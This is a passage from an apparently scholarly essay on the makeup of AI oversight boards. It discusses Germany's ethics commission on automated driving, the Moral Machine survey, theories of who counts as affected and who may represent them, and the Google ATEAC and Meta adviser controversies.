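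The commission's ninth rule prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The members based the rule on human dignity and on a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court. The court had ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that this position is controversial in law and ethics, but said lawmakers should observe it.

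Its members were less sure how much the number of people harmed should matter. They thought it might be justifiable to program cars to injure as few people as possible, provided this reduced the risk to every road user equally. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who those few will be. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and they could not agree on what a car should do if everyone involved was already in danger.

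Meanwhile, members of the public were judging the same dilemmas in an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two groups it should spare. They varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

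The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for older ones. Each decision saved one group and killed the other, so people chose the young about three times in four. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, although Edmond Awad told MIT News that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon".

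About 493,000 respondents also gave details about themselves. Dividing them by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion never reversed a preference. So balancing the German commission on those characteristics would probably not have changed its members' first reactions much. Appointing so many people trained in German constitutional law may have mattered more.

In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. It then included the ban on personal features in its autonomous driving bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). If a car cannot avoid endangering human life, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh lives by those features. In the explanatory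 notes, the government credited the commission and gave its examples, including age. Parliament passed the law that year, and the clause remains in the road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended to May 2026.

The clause omits other parts of the ninth rule, including the ban on offsetting victims against one another. The law requires cars to avoid and reduce harm, but it doesn't specify whether a car may kill one person to save five. It is also hard to tell how much difference the commission made. The government cited the constitution's guarantees of dignity and life, so it might have written the same clause if quite different people had advised it.

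### Should the law follow the commission or the public?

Awad and colleagues don't think governments must obey their survey, but they argue, mainly on practical grounds, that governments should take it seriously. If people reject the rules, they may refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads, whatever ethicists have agreed. Awad and colleagues also expect a strong backlash the first time one of the cars sacrifices a child. The public's preference for sparing children can also be defended on moral grounds, since a child usually has more years of life to lose. If Archard is right that moral theories depend on common sense, a preference found across most of the world is evidence to which a commission should have to respond.

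The survey is weaker evidence of public opinion than its size suggests. Participants selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues say the sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. Forty million decisions make random error tiny but do not correct that bias. Elderly people, who would lose from a rule favouring the young, are probably underrepresented.

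The game also gave visitors no way to choose equal treatment, such as leaving the outcome to chance. Someone who thought cars should ignore age still had to choose between saving an old man and saving a boy, and choosing to save the boy isn't the same as wanting a law requiring every car to do so. The characters' ages and fates were certain too, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic.

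But the strongest objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that a majority's preference is a poor reason to take away equal status, because equal status is supposed to protect people whom the majority values less. Participants also preferred, though less strongly, to save women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. If popularity is reason enough to make cars favour children, it is also a reason to make them favour executives. Anyone who wants only the first rule needs a reason other than popularity.

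The best such argument may be that everyone ages, while few homeless people become executives. A person who lived their whole life under a rule favouring the young would gain from it as a child and lose from it as a pensioner, so the rule need not treat anyone's life as worth less overall. This resembles the commission's argument about vaccination. However, people who are already old when the rule begins would face the extra risk without having had the benefit. The rule therefore fails the commission's test that programming should reduce the risk to every road user equally.

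The commission seems to have the better argument on age. People can accept it without trusting the members as moral experts, because the commission published its reasons and others can check those reasons.

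## Who counts as affected, and who may speak for them?

Carmakers and motorists both had senior figures on the German commission, but its rules also change the risks for pedestrians, cyclists and children who aren't born yet. No board has room for everyone with something at stake, so somebody has to decide which people have a claim to be heard and who may speak for them. A board can, for example, rightly reserve a seat for benefit claimants but give it to someone no claimant would have chosen.

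### Everyone whom a decision affects

The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970 as a principle about governments, and many later writers have extended it to companies. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might give people a claim to vote in another country's elections. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

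The philosopher Robert Goodin defended a conclusion of this kind in a 2007 article. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the argument begins with a problem of timing. Suppose a benefits agency can check either housing claims or disability claims, but not both. Its decision will affect only the group whose claims it checks. Read literally, the all-affected principle gives a vote only to that group, but nobody can tell which group it is until the vote is over.

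The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. That would include almost everyone in the world for almost every decision, because the money and time involved could always be used for something else. The agency could have spent the money on nurses or roads, for example, or the government could have sent it abroad. Goodin accepted this and concluded that the ideal would be "a vote on virtually everything" for almost every person alive. He conceded that this might be wildly impractical, in which case people should look for workable arrangements that come close.

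Lagerspetz replies that we can't use the principle to work out which group comes close to including everyone. If the whole world can't vote, it doesn't follow that the largest feasible group should, because the reasons against a world vote might also be reasons against a national one. People adopted the principle to help them draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading it doesn't help. This is a serious problem for a nine-seat board, because knowing that eight billion people have some claim to a seat doesn't help anyone choose the members.

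Goodin also sees no harm in including too many people, because those with nothing at stake would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out, leaving the decision to the people it affects. Lagerspetz objects that real voters act on prejudice, trivial interests or distaste for how their neighbours live, and imagines 1,000 affected people in an electorate with a million others. If 51% of the million disliked benefit claimants and voted accordingly, they would outvote the rest of the million by 20,000. Even random votes don't cancel exactly. If the affected people split 600 to 400, a million random votes would reverse their decision about 42% of the time.

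### Two narrower principles

Under the rival all-subjected principle, only the people whom a rule binds should have a say in it. Lagerspetz illustrates it with the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. This principle is easier to apply in advance, because the text of a law usually shows whom it binds. But it leaves out people who suffer from a rule without having to obey it, such as those who live downwind of a factory in the next country. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that it would still entitle many foreigners to vote on some laws, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

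In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue instead that people should have power in proportion to their stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options affects their interests. They define interests broadly, as how well a person's life goes, but feeling strongly about a decision isn't enough to justify a larger vote. Under their proposal, someone with no stake gets no formal power. Expertise doesn't confer any either, though experts may persuade the people who vote. They see equal votes in a national election as a special case, justified because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

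This proposal is attractive because it protects minorities. Under equal voting, a majority with little to gain can impose a great loss on a few people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that weighted votes prevent this if everyone votes for their own interests and each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. The winning side then has more at stake in total, so the total gains exceed the total losses. The weights can also give priority to people who are badly off.

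Someone has to measure those stakes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A claimant could use most of it on decisions about the benefits system, but someone who also depended on public housing and a public hospital would soon run out.

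### Who has a say in a benefits check?

In the benefits office described earlier, a program flags claims for investigation and a board chooses between a strict and a lenient setting. The table applies the three principles to six groups. It uses a moderate version of the all-affected principle that counts only significant effects, since Goodin's version would include everyone in the world.

| Group | All-affected | All-subjected | Proportional to stakes |
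|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Yes | Yes | Large share |
| Their families | Yes, if they depend on the payments | Only those with duties under the claim | Large share for dependants |
| Caseworkers | Yes, through their workload | Only as employees following instructions | Moderate share |
| Taxpayers | Hardly, at a few cents each | No, unless being liable to the rules counts | Tiny share each, but large in total |
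| People whose past records trained the program | Mainly in decisions about their data | Not unless they claim again | Small share |
| Future claimants | Yes | Once they claim | Large share, perhaps held by someone else |

Claimants count as affected under every principle, but the principles give different results for everyone else. A claimant's children would have less to live on if payments stopped, but they have no duties under the scheme and so are not subject to it. Caseworkers would have to investigate 900 claims under the strict setting instead of 300. They must follow their employer's instructions, but a purely legal test might treat this as a workplace matter and exclude them.

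People whose old records trained the program have little at stake in the choice of setting, but they have an interest in whether the office keeps and reuses their data. Their records may matter more to other people. If the office used to investigate one neighbourhood more heavily than the rest, it will have found more errors there, and a program trained on those records may learn to flag the people who live there now.

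Most of next year's claimants are alive today, so arguments about unborn people don't apply to them. Lagerspetz argues that unborn people can't take part in a decision, so appointing someone to look after their interests is a way to improve the decision, not a right they hold. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, goes further and argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. Many of next year's claimants have jobs and don't know they will lose them, so they are unlikely to join a claimants' group or apply for a seat. A recent claimant is probably the best available substitute.

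The example of taxpayers shows why it matters how influence is shared. Suppose each error found saves $2,000 and a million taxpayers share the savings. The strict setting finds 90 more errors, which saves $180,000, or 18 cents per taxpayer, but it also puts 510 more people with correct claims under investigation. If everyone had one vote, taxpayers could outvote those people and impose the investigations to save 18 cents each.

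If votes are weighted by stakes, with money as a rough measure, the taxpayers' votes have a total weight of 180,000. The votes on the other side have a total weight of 510 times the harm of a wrongful investigation, so the lenient setting wins if that harm is above about $353. But $2,000 divided by $353 is about 5.7, the same number of wrongful investigations per extra error that divided the board, so whoever sets the weights has already made the board's decision.

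Brighouse and Fleurbaey anticipate a similar complaint, that nobody would need to vote if stakes were so easy to measure. They reply that the weights show how much people care about the result, not which result they prefer. This is a good reply for many decisions, but here everyone already knows that people with correct claims would rather not be investigated.

The sum also left out the 90 people whose errors are found. If they lose $2,000 each, their losses cancel the taxpayers' gain, and the strict setting can never be the better option. Most people would say that an interest in keeping money paid by mistake shouldn't count, or should count for less, but that is a judgement about justice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, so board members who disagree about justice will also disagree about the weights.

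The principles are more useful for spotting who has been left out than for calculating votes. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a tripwire. If a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, something may be wrong. They also note that influence can be weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on particular people. On that basis, claimants have the best case for seats. The board could consult caseworkers and check how the program treats the neighbourhoods in its training records. Taxpayers already have influence through the legislature that sets the budget.

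### What makes someone a representative?

Ten thousand claimants can't sit on a board, so a few people have to represent them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several things this can mean in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Representatives may be authorised, meaning that the people they represent gave them the right to act. They may be accountable, meaning that they must answer for what they do and can lose the position. They may resemble the people they represent (descriptive representation) or act for those people's interests (substantive representation).

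A board member's background does not always show whose interests they will serve. A lawyer who has never claimed benefits might represent claimants very effectively, while a former claimant might vote against their interests at every meeting. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had a higher share of women in its legislature than any other state. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) reports that most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little wish for a political career.

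Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, agrees that representatives should mainly be judged by whether they serve people's interests. She argues that resemblance, in shared experience as well as visible traits, helps with this under certain conditions. One condition is mistrust. If one group has long dominated another, members of the weaker group may not speak frankly to a representative from the stronger one, who may not listen carefully either. Mansbridge cites research by Claudine Gay, which found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also Black. A similar study of women found no such effect, so the benefit seems to depend on how deep the mistrust is. People wrongly accused of fraud by a program have good reason to mistrust the agency that runs it, and might tell another claimant things they would not tell an official.

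Resemblance also helps when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates have not yet taken positions on them. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms tried to renew a design patent featuring the Confederate flag through an amendment to an unrelated bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes that the amendment failed. Her voters could not have asked about the patent during her campaign, because nobody was discussing it. Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023) gives the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress as a more recent example.

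This condition fits AI boards well because members often have to judge tools that did not exist when they were appointed. Their experience may therefore be a better guide to what they will notice than their stated opinions.

Mansbridge's other two conditions concern benefits beyond the decision itself. If a society has treated a group as unfit to govern, seeing its members in power can change what other people think they are capable of. If a group doubts that an institution is legitimate, having members there can make the institution's decisions easier to accept. These benefits could justify a seat even if it never changed a vote. They also explain why a company might offer a seat only to look legitimate.

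The standard objection is that countless groups could ask for seats. In the 1970s the US Congress required the citizens on local health planning boards to broadly represent the area's population. Two critics, James Morone and Theodore Marmor, asked whether that meant seats for left-handers, redheads and Lithuanians. Mansbridge answers that a group's claim to a seat depends on the decision. Left-handers should be heard when a board discusses the design of surgical instruments, because they know something relevant. When the board only has to vote, a right-handed member who would lose their position for ignoring left-handers will serve them just as well.

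Mansbridge thinks one member is rarely enough. Several people from a group can develop ideas together, show colleagues that a concern is widely shared, and sit on more of the committees that settle the details. Most importantly, they can disagree, as two Black members of Congress did in her example. One declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's budget because he chaired the House budget committee, while the other condemned the State Department for refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. Having both in Congress represented Black Americans better than having either one alone.

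The main drawback of choosing representatives who resemble the people they speak for is that it encourages the idea that all members of a group are alike and that nobody else can understand them. Mansbridge therefore prefers flexible arrangements to permanent quotas. A board could reduce the problem by reserving a seat for someone whom the program has investigated, rather than for someone from the demographic group it flags most often. This would also be consistent with the rating experiments described earlier, in which people's demographic groups were poor predictors of their individual judgements.

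### What people know from living under a system

The case for such a seat rests on the claim that people who live under a system notice things that those who run it miss, even if they aren't right about everything. Philosophers call the general view standpoint epistemology. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a standard version in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020): knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people are better placed to learn some things, and research should reflect both facts.

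The claim is most convincing when it concerns things an organisation doesn't record. A benefits office might log "error found" whenever a flagged claimant stops answering letters. Someone who has been through an investigation may know that people with correct claims also stop answering, because they have lost their payslips or are too ill to deal with the forms.

Suppose this explains 40 of the 240 errors that the strict setting seemed to find, and none of the lenient setting's 150. The strict setting then finds only 50 more errors than the lenient one and has the office investigate 550 more people whose claims were correct. That is 11 wrongful investigations for each extra error, instead of 5.7. The five-member board in the earlier example chose the lenient setting by three votes to two, but even its most tolerant member would accept no more than nine wrongful investigations per error, so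 with the corrected figures all five would choose the lenient setting. The former claimant would have changed the vote by reporting a fact, which the office could check by phoning a sample of people who had stopped answering.

Táíwò's example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and the next month residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, maintained that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept the lead level within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents knew that something was wrong long before the state admitted it, but they needed outside scientists with laboratories to prove what it was. They gave their neighbours sample kits, and the scientists relied on them to know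 where to look.

### Who gets into the room?

Táíwò accepts standpoint epistemology but objects to one common way of applying it, deferring to whoever in the room belongs to the affected group. A journalist named Helen once offered Táíwò a story about a poor Black community, saying she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but had not grown up in such a community either, and was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers. People who had grown up there were much less likely to be on the phone with a journalist. Those who reach influential rooms often get there because of the things that make them unlike the people they are supposed to represent. Táíwò calls the result "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

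How a board recruits members can have the same effect. If it advertises online, meets on weekday mornings and asks for a written statement, it will mostly attract former claimants who write well and whose lives have settled down. Many of them will have won their appeals. The people who stopped answering letters know why people stop, but they won't apply. Sharing a racial identity with affected people doesn't guarantee that a decision-maker will protect them, either. The emergency manager who led Flint's switch to river water was African American, like many of the residents.

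Táíwò concedes that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person receiving it may know more than anyone else present. These points are a strong reply to the objection if the board would otherwise have no claimants, since even a claimant who won an appeal has received the letters and waited for the money. The objection is a better argument against only seating claimants and doing nothing more. A board can also recruit through advice centres, pay its members and meet in the evening. It can pay for interviews with people who dropped out, so that one member doesn't have to guess what they would have said. These steps are close to Táíwò's own proposal to build new rooms where affected people and specialists work together, instead of deferring to whoever is already inside.

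Better recruitment doesn't change the fact that no group has a single view. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, asked small groups of Montréal residents to rate streets, partly to train an AI system. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion reduced their disagreements but didn't end them. Mushkani also adjusted an image generator using preferences gathered with 30 community organisations. When residents compared the adjusted version with the original, more than half of their judgements (1,100) favoured neither, while 700 favoured the adjusted version and 300 the original.

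Because claimants can disagree, a board member who says what claimants want is overstating their agreement. But people who disagree about what to do can still share relevant knowledge. Two claimants might disagree about how hard the office should pursue fraud but agree on how long their payments stopped during an investigation. Where claimants disagree about values, their representative can report the range of opinion, and a second claimant on the board makes it harder to leave part of that range out.

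### Delegates, individuals and elected representatives

Boards that want to hear from affected people usually have three kinds of candidate, who differ in what they can claim to offer and in who can remove them.

| | Can claim | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's delegate | Authority to state the organisation's position, and often knowledge of many cases | The organisation, if the board's rules allow it |
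| Individual with direct experience | First-hand knowledge of the system | Usually whoever appointed them |
| Elected representative | A public mandate to make decisions | Voters, at the next election |

A delegate from a welfare charity may have seen thousands of cases, including those of people who gave up, so their evidence is harder to dismiss as one person's unusual experience. But the delegate's authority comes from the charity, and whether they can also speak for claimants depends on how the organisation is run. A claimants' union that elects its officers can claim that claimants chose its delegate, which a charity run by a board of donors cannot, however good its work is. Funding can also divide a delegate's loyalties, as with the patient and consumer representatives on drug committees whose groups took money from the industry. Other board members also have little reason to try to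 persuade a delegate who must follow strict instructions.

An individual with direct experience is free to change their mind, but can speak with authority only about what happened to them. They also have the weakest protection. If the benefits office appoints them, it can decline to renew their term after an awkward question, and claimants can do nothing about it. Nor can claimants do anything if they think the member is doing a bad job, which they might be slow to notice. Mansbridge warns that people tend to scrutinize a representative less closely when that person resembles them. She expects this to ease as more such representatives compete for the role and people can compare them.

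Elected representatives have the clearest right to decide how much error a public program should tolerate, since voters gave them power over such matters and can take it away. But the people a program affects may be a small share of those voters. In a city with a million voters, 10,000 claimants make up 1%, and a politician who ignores them can usually still win re-election. People may also rely on a politician they cannot vote out. An aide to Mickey Leland, a Black congressman from Texas, told the political scientist Carol Swain that Leland had to be the Black congressman for the entire Southwest, although only voters in his own district could re-elect him.

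The right choice depends partly on the board's powers. An advisory board mainly needs information, so individuals with direct experience can be very useful even though nobody elected them. When a board has binding powers, its votes settle conflicts between claimants and other people, so claimants have a stronger reason to want a member they can remove. For example, a claimants' organisation with elected officers could nominate and recall the member, while the benefits office could not.

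## Should people with opposed moral views sit on the same board?

A benefits claimant on a board may find that another member thinks most claimants are cheats. Both might speak for a large part of the public, and each might distrust the board because the other sits on it. In 2019 a dispute of this kind ended a council at Google before it had met.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to consider hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that the council would have eight members and meet four times that year. Members would speak for themselves, not their institutions.

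Five of the eight members were academics, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a retired diplomat who ran a foreign policy think tank; Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google's (2019) biography of James describes a long career in government and on boards, but no work on computing.

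Critics objected to two members, Gibbens and James. Gibbens's company develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against their employer's work on drone images for the US military, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). But most of the anger was about James. An open letter from employees, which Gizmodo reprinted, called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal. By the evening of 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it. The number of employees who signed later reached 2,476, according to Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2019).

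Acquisti had withdrawn on 30 March, saying the council was not "the right forum" for his work on fairness. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reports that Floridi had not known who the other members would be. He recommended that Google remove James, but stayed on because he thought he should try to make a difference before resigning. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the whole council, saying it could not function "in the current environment".

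When Bryson asked Google about its right-leaning choices, the company said it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP" (the Republican Party), according to her account in Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting*. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) later wrote that Google also wanted people who knew things its staff did not, who would say exactly what they thought, and who would listen and change their minds. The company told her that no member was meant to represent a particular class of people.

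These aims conflict. If James represented nobody, her seat gave other conservatives little reason to trust the council. If Google wanted her to win over Republicans, it mattered whether they saw her as their representative, and Google had chosen her without asking them.

The petition's organisers celebrated the closure. According to Business Insider, Bryson told Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". She had expected to spend a full day of the first meeting testing a draft policy on face recognition, and thought disadvantaged communities would be less safe without that meeting. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to "a rage mob". She compared the employees' hostility to what she had faced in 1961, when she was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Virginia.

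### The case for a mixed board

People of all political views use Google's products, and many conservatives already suspected the company of working against them. James wrote that her foundation was worried by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices in its search results, and that the invitation had reassured her. A board made up entirely of Heritage's political opponents would have had trouble reassuring anyone there, even if its advice was fair.

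A mixed board can also lose trust. Suppose the public is split evenly between two sides, and a board drawn only from the first side is trusted by 80% of that side and 20% of the other, or 50% of the public. If adding members from the second side brings both figures to 60%, overall trust rises to 60%. If it raises the second side's trust to 60% but lowers the first side's to 30%, overall trust falls to 45%. Google's council seems to have been closer to the second case, at least among the company's own staff.

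The other main argument for inclusion is that like-minded people miss objections. In *If Google Had Listened to a Conservative* (2019), the Heritage Foundation's senior fellow for technology set out what a conservative would have told the company. He defended AI work for the Pentagon and asked why a company with doubts about working for the US government was expanding its AI research in China, whose government uses new technology to monitor minorities. That is a serious question, and employees who had campaigned against the Pentagon contract might not have thought to ask it. He also supported fewer regulations and hiring talent from abroad, views Google could easily have heard without an outside council.

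The fellow's article also weakens the case for choosing James in particular. If Google wanted a conservative's view of AI, it could have appointed someone at Heritage who worked on technology policy full time. The rating experiments described earlier suggest that a board's choice of conservative matters a good deal.

Members might also have changed one another's minds. Bryson, who describes herself as a liberal, told The Register that she would have tried to persuade James. James wanted other members to question her about any contradiction they saw between her policy views and her acceptance of everyone. But four meetings a year leave little time for this. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that so few meetings could have a meaningful effect on research or products.

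### The case against

The employees argued in their letter that AI systems do the most harm to people who already face discrimination, and gave the example of software that doesn't recognise transgender people. The letter contained no objection to conservatives in general. If a face recognition system misidentified transgender people more often than other people, the council might have to advise whether Google should delay the product until it had fixed the problem. A member who thinks that transgender people's complaints deserve no hearing would give bad advice on that question, however much they knew about the technology.

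Courts treat jurors similarly. A judge can excuse someone who says they would never believe a Muslim witness, because that prejudice makes them unable to do the job. The judge doesn't need to know how the person votes, and an unpopular opinion about taxes would not disqualify them.

Such a member can do damage without winning a vote. A transgender person invited to tell the council about being misidentified might well say less, or refuse to come, if a member had campaigned against legal protection for transgender people. This is the kind of mistrust that Mansbridge described.

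The letter also claimed that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", which is less persuasive. A company that appoints eight people who disagree can't be endorsing everything they believe, and if appointment did mean endorsement, no board could include people with opposing views. A seat does give its holder some prestige, but that is a reason to explain the choice publicly, which Google failed to do.

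The letter also demanded that Google put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the centre of decision-making". Google could have met this demand and kept James on the board. Meeting it would probably have helped transgender people more than removing her, since her departure alone would not have given any of them a seat.

### Disagreement about policy and disagreement about who counts

Both arguments can be right if they apply to different kinds of disagreement. The philosopher John Rawls offers a way to tell these kinds apart in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people who reason carefully will always disagree about morality and religion, because the evidence is complex and people with different life experiences weigh the same considerations differently. A view can therefore be reasonable even if it is wrong.

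Reasonable people, in this sense, offer fair terms of cooperation to others as free and equal citizens, and keep to those terms if others do. They also accept that careful people may reject their moral or religious outlook, so they don't use political power to impose it. Rawls was writing about citizens and basic laws, and thought that unreasonable people keep their rights. Nobody has a right to a seat on an advisory board, so refusing someone a seat is a much smaller step than taking away their vote.

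On a board overseeing the benefits office, for example, one member might accept three wrongful investigations to find one more error, and another might accept eight. They disagree about policy, and a board should have room for both. A third member might disagree with them about whose interests count, and would accept three wrongful investigations if the claimants were born in the country but 30 if they were immigrants, although each investigation does the same harm.

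The same distinction applies to other subjects:

| Subject | About policy | About who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | How many people should a country admit? | Does a false match matter less if the person is an immigrant? |
| Transgender people | What should identity documents record? | Does a system have to work for them? |
| Religion | Should religious employers be exempt from some equality laws? | Does wrongly deleting a church's posts matter less? |

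A board could therefore require members to give the same harm equal weight, whoever suffers it. This rule would apply regardless of party, excluding a progressive who dismisses the church's deleted posts as well as a conservative who dismisses the immigrant's false match. It favours people who believe in equality, but it is hard to see how a board could oversee fair treatment otherwise.

The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about what the harm is. Suppose software guesses customers' gender and labels 100 transgender women as men. One board member counts 100 errors. Another, who believes that nobody can change sex, counts none and can still honestly claim to give every error the same weight. If the label then locks 30 of the women out of their accounts, both members can count 30 lockouts, and the rule requires both to take those lockouts as seriously as anyone else's. But many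 transgender people would say that the label itself is a harm, and the rule leaves the board to settle that dispute. Some of them will reasonably feel that it should have been settled before the board's members were chosen.

Opponents could also apply the rule in reverse. James calls herself "pro-life", and many opponents of abortion believe that its supporters deny the equal standing of unborn children. If such a denial were grounds for exclusion, each side could bar most of the other. A council on face recognition can avoid this problem by limiting the rule to views about people whose faces the system scans. That is harder for a board overseeing a medical chatbot that answers questions about abortion, and such a board should probably treat the status of the unborn as a matter on which reasonable people differ.

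It is unclear whether James's disagreement with her critics was about policy or about who counts. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James "denies trans people exist", which would be a disagreement about who counts. James professed "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". The foundation's opposition to regulating carbon emissions is plainly a matter of policy, and so is its hard line on immigration if it concerns only whom the country should admit. Its opposition to legal protections for LGBTQ people could come from concern for religious employers or from a belief that LGBTQ people deserve less. James's answer to a direct question about the face recognition policy would have been better evidence of her views than her employer's positions.

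Judging people by their employer can be crude, as a postscript Bryson added in 2024 shows. Quoting Wikipedia, she noted that conservatives and allies of Donald Trump had criticized James while James ran Heritage. James's successor, Kevin Roberts, described the foundation's role as "institutionalizing Trumpism".

### Who would draw the line?

Even when a rule is fair, a company that applies it may be thinking about its own political problems. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and suggested that the company may have chosen Gibbens and James to appease its critics on the right. It isn't clear that employees should apply the rule instead. Those who signed the letter knew a lot about the technology, but nobody had chosen them to speak for the public or for transgender people.

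Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness proposed using international human rights law as the framework and excluding anyone with a record of discriminatory or abusive behavior. The advantage is that governments of many kinds agreed on the main texts long before anyone was choosing an AI board. However, the texts don't settle the disputed cases. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bans discrimination by sex, religion and political opinion, among other things, but does not mention gender identity, so James's supporters and her critics could both appeal to it.

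A mixed selection panel could apply the rule instead. Suppose three of its six members come from each side of politics and excluding a candidate takes four votes. Nobody could then be excluded unless at least one panellist from their own side agreed. But if one side as a whole holds a minority in contempt, its three panellists could block the exclusion of a candidate who does too, which could put people the board is supposed to protect at risk.

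Whoever chooses the board's members should publish the selection criteria before naming anyone. Raicu and Rashida Richardson, then of the AI Now Institute, both criticised companies for keeping their criteria private. Candidates also need to know who else has been invited, so that they can object or decline before the public announcement.

### Meta's adviser on bias

In August 2025 Meta took on Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, to advise on political bias in its AI. This was part of a lawsuit settlement, as Duffy reported in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Starbuck had sued in April, alleging that Meta's chatbot repeatedly and falsely said he had taken part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He sought $5 million, and Meta did not disclose whether it paid him anything, according to Attitude,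 a British LGBTQ magazine.

Meta and Starbuck presented the deal as a success. In a joint statement quoted by LegalReader, they said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and on reducing political bias since it began talking to Starbuck. In Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, Starbuck predicted that their work on AI training could become an industry standard. Attitude reported widespread criticism from LGBTQ advocacy groups.

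Starbuck has a better claim to advise Meta than his critics might admit. He is an affected person in the sense used earlier, since the chatbot falsely told people he had joined a riot, and he knows what it takes to get a company to correct such a claim. But this doesn't make him a good judge of bias in every direction. A lawsuit is also an odd way to choose an adviser, because it favors people with the money and public profile to sue.

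A single adviser can also make a system less balanced by giving good advice. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 false claims about conservatives and 100 about progressives. A conservative adviser finds half of those about conservatives, and Meta corrects them. The chatbot is now more accurate, but it makes twice as many false claims about progressives as about conservatives. The remedy is a second adviser who looks for the errors that the first is likely to miss. The same argument supported a conservative seat at Google, so anyone who accepted it in 2019 has reason to accept it here.

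### Religious leaders

Technology companies also discuss ethics with religious leaders. Microsoft's president met Pope Francis in early 2019, according to O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Such advisers would be among the first people barred if boards excluded anyone with conservative views about sex and gender. The Catholic Church does not ordain women or marry same-sex couples, and many other religious bodies have similar teachings. A rule that required members to give equal weight to equal harms would let a bishop hold those beliefs, as long as the bishop took a gay user's complaint about a system as seriously as a parishioner's.

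Rawls held that people may argue from their faith, but that on basic political questions they should in due course also give reasons that people outside it can accept. This condition suits religious advisers well. A bishop might object that an AI companion for teenagers offends God's plan for the family, and could also point to evidence that it leaves teenagers lonelier. The German commission on self-driving cars, which included a bishop, gave reasons for its rules that atheists and believers can assess equally well.

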